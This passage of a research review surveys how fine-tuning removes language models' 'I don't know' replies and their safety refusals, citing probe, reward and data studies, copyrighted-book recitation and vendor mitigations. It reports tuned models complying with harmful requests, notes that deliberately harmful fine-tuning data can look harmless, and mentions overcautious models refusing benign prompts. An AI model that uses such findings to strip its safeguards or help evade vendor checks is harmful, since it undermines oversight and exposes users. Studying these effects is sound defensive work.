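They then trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained on "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it learned to decline such questions. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but to randomly chosen questions, and it declined questions it could answer about as often as questions it couldn't. A customer who wants to teach a model when to decline therefore has to pair the refusals with questions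 that are unfamiliar to the model.

These results fit those for the GPT models in FineTuneBench, which were trained on files that answered every question and then answered questions about future events too. The loss also suggests that training on such a file should remove the refusals before the model learns the facts. Suppose that a model refuses questions about invented people with probability 0.9. Only 0.1 is left for all other replies, so refusing alone adds at least $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss on the first token. If the model refuses with probability 0.1 instead, this part of the loss falls to about 0.1, even if the model still hasn't learned how much Falekefud Rabajevu weighs. All 150 examples train the model not to refuse, but only one teaches his weight. Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar order in their experiments, where the model learned the question-and-answer format in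 the first epoch or two and the new facts later.

Gemini learned neither the facts nor the tendency to answer. This makes it more likely that Google's training barely changed the model, or that the test questions never reached the tuned version.

### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning can discourage declining even more directly. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Suppose that a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one costs $c$, and declining earns $d$. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns more on average by answering when

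$$p > \frac{c+d}{a+c}$$

A common reward scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that training with this reward therefore discourages the model from declining any question in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested two reward schemes that differed only in the reward for declining to answer. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also gave −3, answering was the better choice if the model had any chance of being right, and it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining gave 0, answering was the better choice only if the chance of being right was above 0.6, and the model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions.

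Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary reward training affects refusals. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 solvable problems from mathematics competitions. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. They tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, and 246 competition problems that they had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a number.

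Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, no model declined more than 16% of the questions in any of the three tests. The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 80%, is relative to starting rates that were already low.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the four models now declined 70% to 99% of the questions in each test. The smallest model declined only 1% to 35% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable math problems mostly fell by 5 points or less. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, while replacing 50% lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average accuracy from about 36% to 25%.

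It isn't clear how well these models learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones outside mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so it may have started declining answerable factual questions too. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) extended the approach by also rewarding a 3-billion-weight model for identifying what information was missing. The model became better at declining and largely kept its performance on answerable questions.

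Rewards can also make a model decline almost everything. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen 3 4B declined about 99% or more of a set of mathematics problems under two reward schemes and fewer than 1% under a third. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also found that the result depended on the reward. Their model either kept answering school mathematics problems or declined at least 99% of them, including ones it could solve.

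Under Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, where this split occurs depends on how the reward for declining compares with the model's average reward for answering. Their model got about 70% of its answers right before training. If the reward for a right answer is 1, declining becomes the better choice on average when the reward for "I don't know" is much more than 0.7. Ideally the model would apply the threshold to each question separately, but training can push it towards one policy for all of them.

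### Training for reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack necessary information. In one, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, ask about recent events or have no known answer.

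The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. After reasoning training, the models appropriately declined to answer 24% less often on average. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most.

When s1.1 reasoned for longer, it was more accurate on solvable problems but declined unsolvable ones no more often, and sometimes less often. Its written reasoning often included doubts but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. The average covers only two pairs of older models, so it may not hold for current reasoning models.

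The benchmark also tested the original Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was about as good at declining to answer as other leading models. Its refusals in FineTuneBench are therefore unlikely to come from an unusual readiness to decline.

### General instructions

General instruction data can increase or reduce refusals, depending on what it contains. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models with a checkpoint released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased appropriate refusals compared with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. But on questions that lacked necessary context, appropriate refusals fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data had few such questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for checkable answers, then reduced refusals overall.

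Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) trained the Qwen 3 4B base model on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. It refused 4 times, although only 36% of the claims in its biographies had support in Wikipedia. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version refused 243 times. Because the training started from a base model, this result shows that training on general instructions can fail to teach refusals, but it doesn't show that such training removes refusals a model has already learned.

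| Kind of training | Model | What happened to declining |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, full fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | fell to 0% |
| New facts, LoRA (Shen and colleagues) | the same two models | fell to between 0% and 15% |
| Rewards for solving mathematics (Shi, Zhao and Song) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | fell from 30% to 8% on unanswerable word problems |
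| Reasoning (Kirichenko and colleagues) | two pairs with 32 and 70 billion weights | fell by 24% on average |
| General instructions and preferences (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B base | mostly rose, but fell where context was missing |

These studies used different tests, so we can't directly compare the sizes of the changes. Still, they give little reason to expect knowledge refusals to survive effective training on data that contains only answers.

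### Removing only the refusals the customer wants gone

Further training has to remove refusals only for the facts it teaches. A customer who teaches a model that Marta Reis runs the Lisbon office wants it to answer when asked who runs that office. But if nothing in the training file says who runs the Oslo office, the model should still say it doesn't know.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, finds the training questions that a model can't answer, then replaces or qualifies their answers to train the model to express uncertainty. The model became better at declining questions it couldn't answer, including in tasks outside the training data. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the idea by weighting each example according to how well the model already knows it.

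R-Tuning works for a customer who wants to teach a task or a style, but it conflicts with teaching new facts. The model doesn't know who runs the Lisbon office, so R-Tuning would mark as uncertain the answer the customer wants to teach. When Shen and colleagues tried R-Tuning on their new facts, the models declined to answer only 0% to 19% of the unknown questions.

Becker and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It splits each training reply into separate claims, tests the base model with several questions about each one, and removes those the model can't recall consistently. Trained on this data, Qwen 3 4B refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies instead of 4, and the share of supported claims in the rest rose from 36% to 56%. But the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The method also turns some training replies into refusals, which may matter more than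 removing unknown claims. An older method that removed such claims using a cruder test produced only 3 refusals.

Another option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary question-and-answer data, after which it declined to answer much less often. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states, on the original model. The probe could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model, so the distinction was still present in its internal states but mostly no longer affected whether it declined.

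They also report that the model's honesty rebounded after 60 training steps on "I don't know" examples. This is weaker evidence, because a model can score better on unanswerable questions by refusing everything more often. The gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is a better measure. After training on medical questions, that gap averaged about 35 points across five tests. Retraining on "I don't know" examples narrowed it to 24.

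Shi, Wang and colleagues' method instead restores some of the original weights. It resets those that matter most for declining to answer and least for the customer's task, then makes small corrections to fit the rest of the model. This widened the gap to 46 points without reducing accuracy on the medical task. The method needed only 256 examples, but it requires direct access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

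Customers can add examples of declining to their fine-tuning data, but the results are mixed. When Shen and colleagues added as many of these examples as new facts, the models declined 49% to 81% of unknown questions. That score doesn't measure whether they also declined questions they could answer. In a similar test by Shi, Wang and colleagues, with a smaller share of these examples, the model declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

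Shen and colleagues' own method, SEAT, comes closest to what the customer wants. It freezes a random 80% of the weights and trains the rest. It also makes a copy of each training question with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalises the model for answering the copy differently from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\, D$$

Here $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the copies, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. In the Lisbon example, the model would learn to name Marta Reis, and the penalty would keep it from naming anyone for an office in "Qorvash".

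Models trained this way learned the facts and still declined 95% to 100% of the unknown questions. They also answered 99% of a set of well-known factual questions correctly, so they weren't refusing everything. With Llama trained on the invented contracts, freezing weights and adding the penalty together preserved 95% of the refusals, compared with 81% for freezing alone and 63% for the penalty alone. However, the researchers tested the new facts only on the training questions, so the models might still refuse reworded versions.

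Ordinary fine-tuning services don't offer such a penalty. A customer can imitate it by adding questions about invented offices to the training file, with the original model's refusals as the replies. Stating a rule in the prompt may also help, but models follow such rules loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. Either way, the customer needs to test the tuned model on rewordings of the Lisbon question, on offices missing from the file, and on ordinary questions it could answer before tuning.

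## Do safety refusals survive ordinary customer fine-tuning?

Safety refusals survive fine-tuning on some kinds of harmless data but not on others. After training on maths problems or medical exam questions, most models refuse harmful requests about as often as before. After training on a general collection of instructions and replies, many models comply with at least a fifth of harmful requests.

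### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary customer fine-tuning can compromise safety in two models of the time. They had in mind customers such as a company that tunes a model to tutor high-school students and assumes the vendor's safety training still works. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and applied full fine-tuning to Llama 2 7B Chat.

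Their main datasets were Alpaca, a large set generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand. Both consist of everyday requests with helpful answers. To test the tuned models, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

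After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it slightly less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Training for more epochs did not always have this effect, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

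Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes without testing either. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless, since every example rewards an answer rather than a refusal. In the first case, the tuned model may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while in the second it may still recognize harmful requests but answer them.

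### A test of 138 tuned models

In November 2026, a much larger study measured both refusals and whether harmfulness could still be detected in the models' internal states. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets. The models have public weights, come from five families and have 8 to 32 billion weights each. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain instructions, with Code-Alpaca limited to programming requests. GSM8K and MedQA contain questions with one right answer, drawn from school maths and medical exams respectively.

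Each LoRA run trained a rank-16 adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. Eight models, five datasets and three random seeds produced 120 tuned models. The researchers also fully fine-tuned two of the original models on the three instruction datasets, which added 18 more.

They then tested every model on 288 harmful requests. Two language models classified the answers as complying or not, and their labels matched in 98% of cases. A lecture or a safe alternative counted as not complying.

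Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 tuned models, depending largely on the type of training data. Among models tuned with LoRA, it rose this much in 63 of the 72 trained on instruction data, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on maths or medical questions. It also rose this much in all 18 models with full fine-tuning. The total of 84 therefore reflects the researchers' choice of datasets and can't be used to estimate how often refusals weaken in real customers' models.

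The table gives the range of harmful compliance across datasets and seeds, in percent:

| Model | Before | LoRA, instruction data | LoRA, maths and medical questions | Full fine-tuning, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 | not tested |
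| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | maths 24.3–35.8, medical 0.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 | not tested |

The contrast is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B. The original model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca it began a numbered plan, but after the same amount of training on maths problems it still refused. In some other models, such as Gemma 3 12B, training on the maths and medical questions even reduced harmful compliance slightly.

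The main exception is OLMo 2 13B, which lost many of its refusals after training on maths problems. This happened with all three seeds, so the loss wasn't due to one unlucky run. Cao and colleagues don't explain why this model reacted differently. A customer who fine-tunes a model on maths problems will therefore probably keep its refusals, but still has to test for them.

### Full fine-tuning, the amount of training and chance

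On the same instruction data, full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. The two ranges overlapped slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen3 8B the best result with full fine-tuning (40.6%) was worse than the worst with LoRA (33.7%). This agrees with the earlier finding by Biderman, Portes and colleagues that LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier abilities.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at different amounts of data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca for five epochs. With full fine-tuning, 100 examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a LoRA adapter, compliance was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. In Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 7.3%, compliance with LoRA was only 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000.

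These results may make full fine-tuning look more dangerous than it would be for a careful customer. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to 28% after 5,000, where guessing would score about 25%. A customer would probably notice that the model had become much worse overall and discard it. With LoRA, the score never fell below 65%, so the loss of refusals after 5,000 examples would be much easier to miss.

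The LoRA results also show why a short test job can mislead. With Guo and colleagues' batch size of 32, five epochs on 100 examples take at most 20 steps, while five epochs on 5,000 take nearly 800. A customer who trains on a small file, finds the refusals intact and then trains on the full file hasn't tested the model that users will get.

Harmful compliance after fine-tuning also depends on the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples and the adapter's starting weights. Between three LoRA runs that differed only in the seed, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The largest gap was in Qwen3 14B after training on Code-Alpaca, where the three runs ended at 10%, 13% and 36%. Full fine-tuning could vary even more. Three runs of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly ended at 53.5%, 68.8% and 84.4%. So a safety test on one tuned model doesn't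 show that the next one is safe, even if the customer uploads the same file.

### What the tuned models still register

A model that complies with more harmful requests may have stopped recognising them as harmful, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to every tuned version of that model. If they had trained a new probe each time, it might have found the information in a different place, and they wouldn't have known whether the original signal was still there.

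They read the states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at these two positions.

At each point, the researchers measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

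Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a kind. They divided the tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's, so 1 means that the separation is unchanged. The medians were:

| Where the probe reads | Refusals weakened (84 models) | Refusals kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| end of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

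Fine-tuning changed the models' internal states at the end of the request, but the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests there as well as before. This held in every tuned model, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

Just before the answer, much of the separation was gone in the models whose refusals had weakened. The gap between the average scores fell to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing 0.53 by 1.3 gives 0.41, close to the measured 0.38. (The two needn't match exactly, because each figure is a median over many models.)

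Harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. With the original cut-off between the two kinds, the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It still scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in at least 98% of pairs.

The harmful requests that a model complied with had usually drifted furthest toward the harmless average. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that the tuned models still refused had a median score of 0.62, and those they complied with had a median of 0.39. When measured at the end of the request, the ones they complied with still scored 0.95.

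This is strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't make models forget how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had already found the same thing after training on harmful examples, and Cao and colleagues extended the finding to harmless data. Shi, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for knowledge refusals.

The figure of 1.03 may overstate how intact the signal is at the end of the request. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe could partly have learned to recognise the style of each collection. Matching the requests by length made no difference, but the probe was less accurate, even in the original models, on requests from collections not used to train it. On these requests, in the models with weakened refusals, it kept 0.84 of its separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer, so the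 contrast between the two positions remains but is smaller.

### Does the fading signal cause the lost refusals?

Across all 138 models, the more harmful compliance rose, the less separation remained in the signal just before the answer. The rank correlation was −0.87, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the weaker signal causes the model to stop refusing, and they have good reasons not to.

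A probe shows that information is present in a model's states, but not that the model uses it. The probed position also makes a causal argument harder, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. A model about to write "1. Plan the heist" will be in a different state from one about to write "I can't", whatever made it choose those words. The fading signal could therefore be a result of the decision to comply rather than its cause.

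Some of the lost separation just before the answer probably has nothing to do with safety, because training also changes this position in general. As a check, the researchers built a probe for whether a request was longer than usual, which is unrelated to harm. Its separation there also fell, to 0.72 in the models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in those that didn't. Separation by harmfulness still tracked the refusals much more closely than separation by length did.

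The size of the effect also differs by model. Qwen3 32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation, even though training on instruction data raised its harmful compliance by 11 to 20 points. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of theirs, but their compliance rose by at most 8 points. If the signal directly controlled refusals, we would expect the Gemma models to have lost more refusals than Qwen3 32B.

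The order of events also doesn't establish that the fall in the signal weakens refusals. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the signal had already fallen to a median of 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. That order is consistent with a causal link, but it could also occur if a third change caused both, because visible answers often lag behind internal changes.

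Guo and colleagues came close to testing directly whether refusals return when the original signal is put back into a tuned model. They ran a harmful request through Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning, and copied the original model's internal state into the tuned one at the position where the answer begins. They then compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliant words. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original model's preference for refusing, and copying the tuned model's state into the original removed that preference.

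The figure is less impressive than it sounds because, after the last layer, a model only turns its state into scores for the next token. Copying that state therefore copies almost any difference between the two models' first words, including differences in spelling or tone. Copying states from earlier layers is more informative, and there the effect was smaller and grew gradually with depth.

The researchers also scored refusal words and compliant words at each layer of the model. In the tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. The tuned model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to answer was stronger.

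Guo and colleagues describe this as broken routing. In their account, safety training builds a narrow path from the recognition of harm to the words of a refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs the path near the output while leaving the recognition alone. They support it with a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For harmful request $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. They compute

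$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

and take its largest eigenvalue. If this is high, there is some direction in which a small change to the weights would greatly alter the probability of refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's MLP matrices. In a comparison model that they had trained on science questions, the same measure for right answers rose only 1.2-fold.

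Some of that rise would occur no matter how the refusals weakened. The gradient for a refusal word grows as the word's probability falls, so any model that has become less likely to refuse will tend to score higher on this measure. That doesn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones, so the location of the change may still be informative. But Cao and colleagues found the change earlier, with the signal visibly fading by halfway through the layers in five of their eight models.

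The evidence from both studies is consistent with broken routing but doesn't prove it. A better experiment would adjust only the harmfulness signal, in the middle layers where it starts to fade, and check whether the model again refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Which harmless data do the damage?

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on each of seven datasets of true/false questions, maths problems, multiple-choice questions and sentences to complete. The datasets had between about 5,000 and 100,000 examples. In their usual format, none of them raised harmful compliance above 0% on a standard set of harmful instructions. On a second set, the original model had complied with 19% of requests, and the tuned models complied with fewer. Fine-tuning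 on Alpaca had raised the same model's harmful compliance to 16.1%.

On OpenAI's service, the researchers tuned GPT-3.5 on one of these datasets, and it went from 0% to 0.19%, or about one harmful request in 500. They concluded that ordinary customers with this kind of data are unlikely to lose refusals by accident. (They also showed that people who set out to remove refusals can do it with task data that looks harmless.)

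The form of the examples seems to matter more than their subject. Code-Alpaca covers only programming, yet it weakened refusals in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Its prompts are instructions, like those in Alpaca and Dolly and most of the harmful requests in these tests. Training on such data may make a model more likely to start helping as soon as it reads an instruction. Maths problems look quite different, so a model may learn to solve them without changing how it responds to "Write" or "Explain". This explanation is a guess, though it would fit the finding of Qi, Panda and colleagues that refusals depend largely on the first few words of the answer. OLMo 2 13B is a counterexample, because it lost refusals after fine-tuning on maths problems.

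If the guess is right, many customers have the riskier kind of data. Training data for classifying invoices or giving one-word facts resembles the maths and medical questions, while training data for writing replies to customers' requests resembles Alpaca.

A second explanation is that particular examples are responsible. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 13% of harmful requests after full training on 100 random examples from Alpaca, and with 71% after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that the researchers had selected as risky. Guan and colleagues, in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), likewise found that a small number of unusual harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety.

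Many of the risky examples that He and colleagues found were lists or maths questions. They also report that random maths data did more harm than random instruction data. Eiras and colleagues found the opposite in the same model, as did Cao and colleagues in seven of their eight models. One difference is that He and colleagues trained on 100 examples for five epochs, while Eiras and colleagues trained on thousands of examples once. Perhaps a model that repeatedly sees a small set of maths answers learns mostly to begin with an answer, while one that sees thousands learns the task. Nobody has tested this explanation, so maths data can't yet be called safe in general.

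Guo and colleagues tested whether refusals survive fine-tuning without risky examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that each of two published methods ranked as least likely to do harm. The resulting models complied with 53% and 67% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on random examples. Filtering customers' files for risky examples would therefore reduce the damage in this setting, but most of it would remain.

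The figure for random examples is surprisingly high, since He and colleagues got only 13% with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They tested an older Llama model with different requests and a stricter judge, which counted only the most harmful answers. The gap is still large enough to suggest that some models lose their refusals much more easily than others, and that the choice of examples matters most in models that are otherwise fairly robust.

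A third possibility is that the damage depends on how closely the customer's data resemble the vendor's safety data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by doing the safety training themselves. Starting from the Llama 2 7B base model, they made several chat models, each trained on safety examples that were similar to a future customer's data, dissimilar to it or chosen at random. They expected refusals learned from similar examples to wear off more, because those refusals would rest on a narrow range of prompts that the customer's data would then overwrite.

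With 5,000 safety examples, the models started at about 7% harmful compliance. After further training on Alpaca, harmful compliance rose to 44.7% for models whose safety data was similar to Alpaca and 39.7% for those whose safety data was dissimilar. The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points comes from runs in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the customer's data. Without that addition, the gaps were 3 to 7 points, and in one comparison the random safety data did worse than the similar data. Similarity may matter, but the customer's training had a much larger effect, raising harmful compliance by more than 30 points in either case.

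Hsiung and colleagues' results also suggest that the type of task is an unreliable guide to whether refusals survive. One of their datasets, SAMSum, pairs chat conversations with short summaries. Summarising is a narrow task with a reference answer for each example, but training on it raised harmful compliance from about 7% to between 36% and 39%. This may be partly because their own safety training was probably weaker than Meta's. Summaries are also free text, unlike the choice of an option in a medical exam.

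The newest explanation, from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), is that when a customer's data trains a model to answer harmless requests it would previously have refused, the model can, under some conditions, start complying with harmful ones too.

Safety refusals could be connected to the knowledge refusals in FineTuneBench, where the training data also answered questions that a model would at first have refused. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that several kinds of refusal share a core. If safety and knowledge refusals do too, successful training on new facts might weaken safety refusals as a side effect. But FineTuneBench's very short answers make its training file resemble the task data that usually does little harm. Without a test on harmful requests, we don't know which effect would be stronger.

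These accounts are partly compatible, because broken routing describes what changes inside the model and the others describe which data cause the change. None of them yet predicts how a given customer's file will affect a given model, and the differences between seeds limit how well any of them could.

### Copyrighted books

Most of this evidence comes from models with public weights, and the only closed model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now very old. Some related evidence on newer closed models comes from a different restriction, which is that vendors train their models not to recite long passages from copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether that restriction survives fine-tuning. They tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the vendors' own services, and also tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights.

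The models were fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might choose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o responded to such summaries with its own prose. On average, about 7% of a book's words appeared in its output in matching runs of five or more words, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single runs of more than 460 words.

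Models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels recited books by more than 30 other writers. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect, while training on machine-written stories had little. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pre-training, so the researchers think that fine-tuning on familiar literary text restores a model's access to other text it memorised in pre-training.

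The headline percentages need careful reading because they add up matches over many attempts at each passage, and most of the matching runs were short. In the tests on authors outside the training data, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But these longer runs covered large parts of some famous books, including 69% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output and 42% of *Sapiens* in Gemini's.

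In an experiment with Llama 3.1 405B, instruction tuning suppressed memorised text without erasing it. The base model could reproduce up to 92% of a book. The instruction-tuned version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5% of each tested book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised the range to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning seems to leave a model's knowledge of harmful subjects in place in much the same way.

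The parallel with safety refusals is loose. In the earlier experiments, customers trained a model on harmless requests and it then helped with crimes. Here the model was tested on the same task it was trained on, with other books, which is a smaller step. GPT-4o also hadn't refused the test prompts before training, so fine-tuning removed a habit of paraphrasing more than a refusal.

The study does show that, at least with this much training text, Google's fine-tuning service can override something Gemini 2.5 Pro learned in instruction tuning, even if FineTuneBench's results for Gemini 1.5 suggested that the service was too weak to do this. A separate output filter, which fine-tuning doesn't change, still blocked some replies. For books including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, the tuned Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation.

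## How can a vendor keep refusals in place, and at what cost?

The filter that stopped a tuned Gemini from reciting *Twilight* acts on the model's answers after fine-tuning. A vendor can also act earlier by screening the customer's data, adding safety examples, limiting how training changes the model, testing the result before release, and repairing a model whose refusals have weakened.

### Screening the customer's data

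Microsoft automatically checks the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message that lists the categories. The customer doesn't pay for the failed job, and Microsoft says it does not store the training data for these checks.

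This has no downside for most customers, but it could be an obstacle for a company that wants a model to sort abusive posts, because the training file has to contain abusive posts.

Screening mainly stops customers whose files are openly harmful. It does little against accidental damage, since a harmless file contains nothing for the check to find. Even when Guo and colleagues trained only on the instruction examples that two methods ranked as least risky, most of the damage remained. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that deliberately harmful data can also look harmless.

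### Adding safety examples

A vendor can also mix harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, into the customer's file. The classic experiment is in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). At the time, many public models had learned to follow instructions from datasets with hardly any refusals. The researchers added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained three base models on the mixtures.

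When safety examples made up about 3% of the training data, the models became much safer, and their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than a point. Without those examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that researchers checked by hand.

With 2,000 safety examples, however, LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...?") gave less protection against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than examples phrased as instructions did.

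Bianchi and colleagues taught refusals to base models, but a vendor wants to preserve the refusals a chat model already has. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples, then gave it six sets of harmful prompts. Two sets were plain requests, and four were written to get around refusals.

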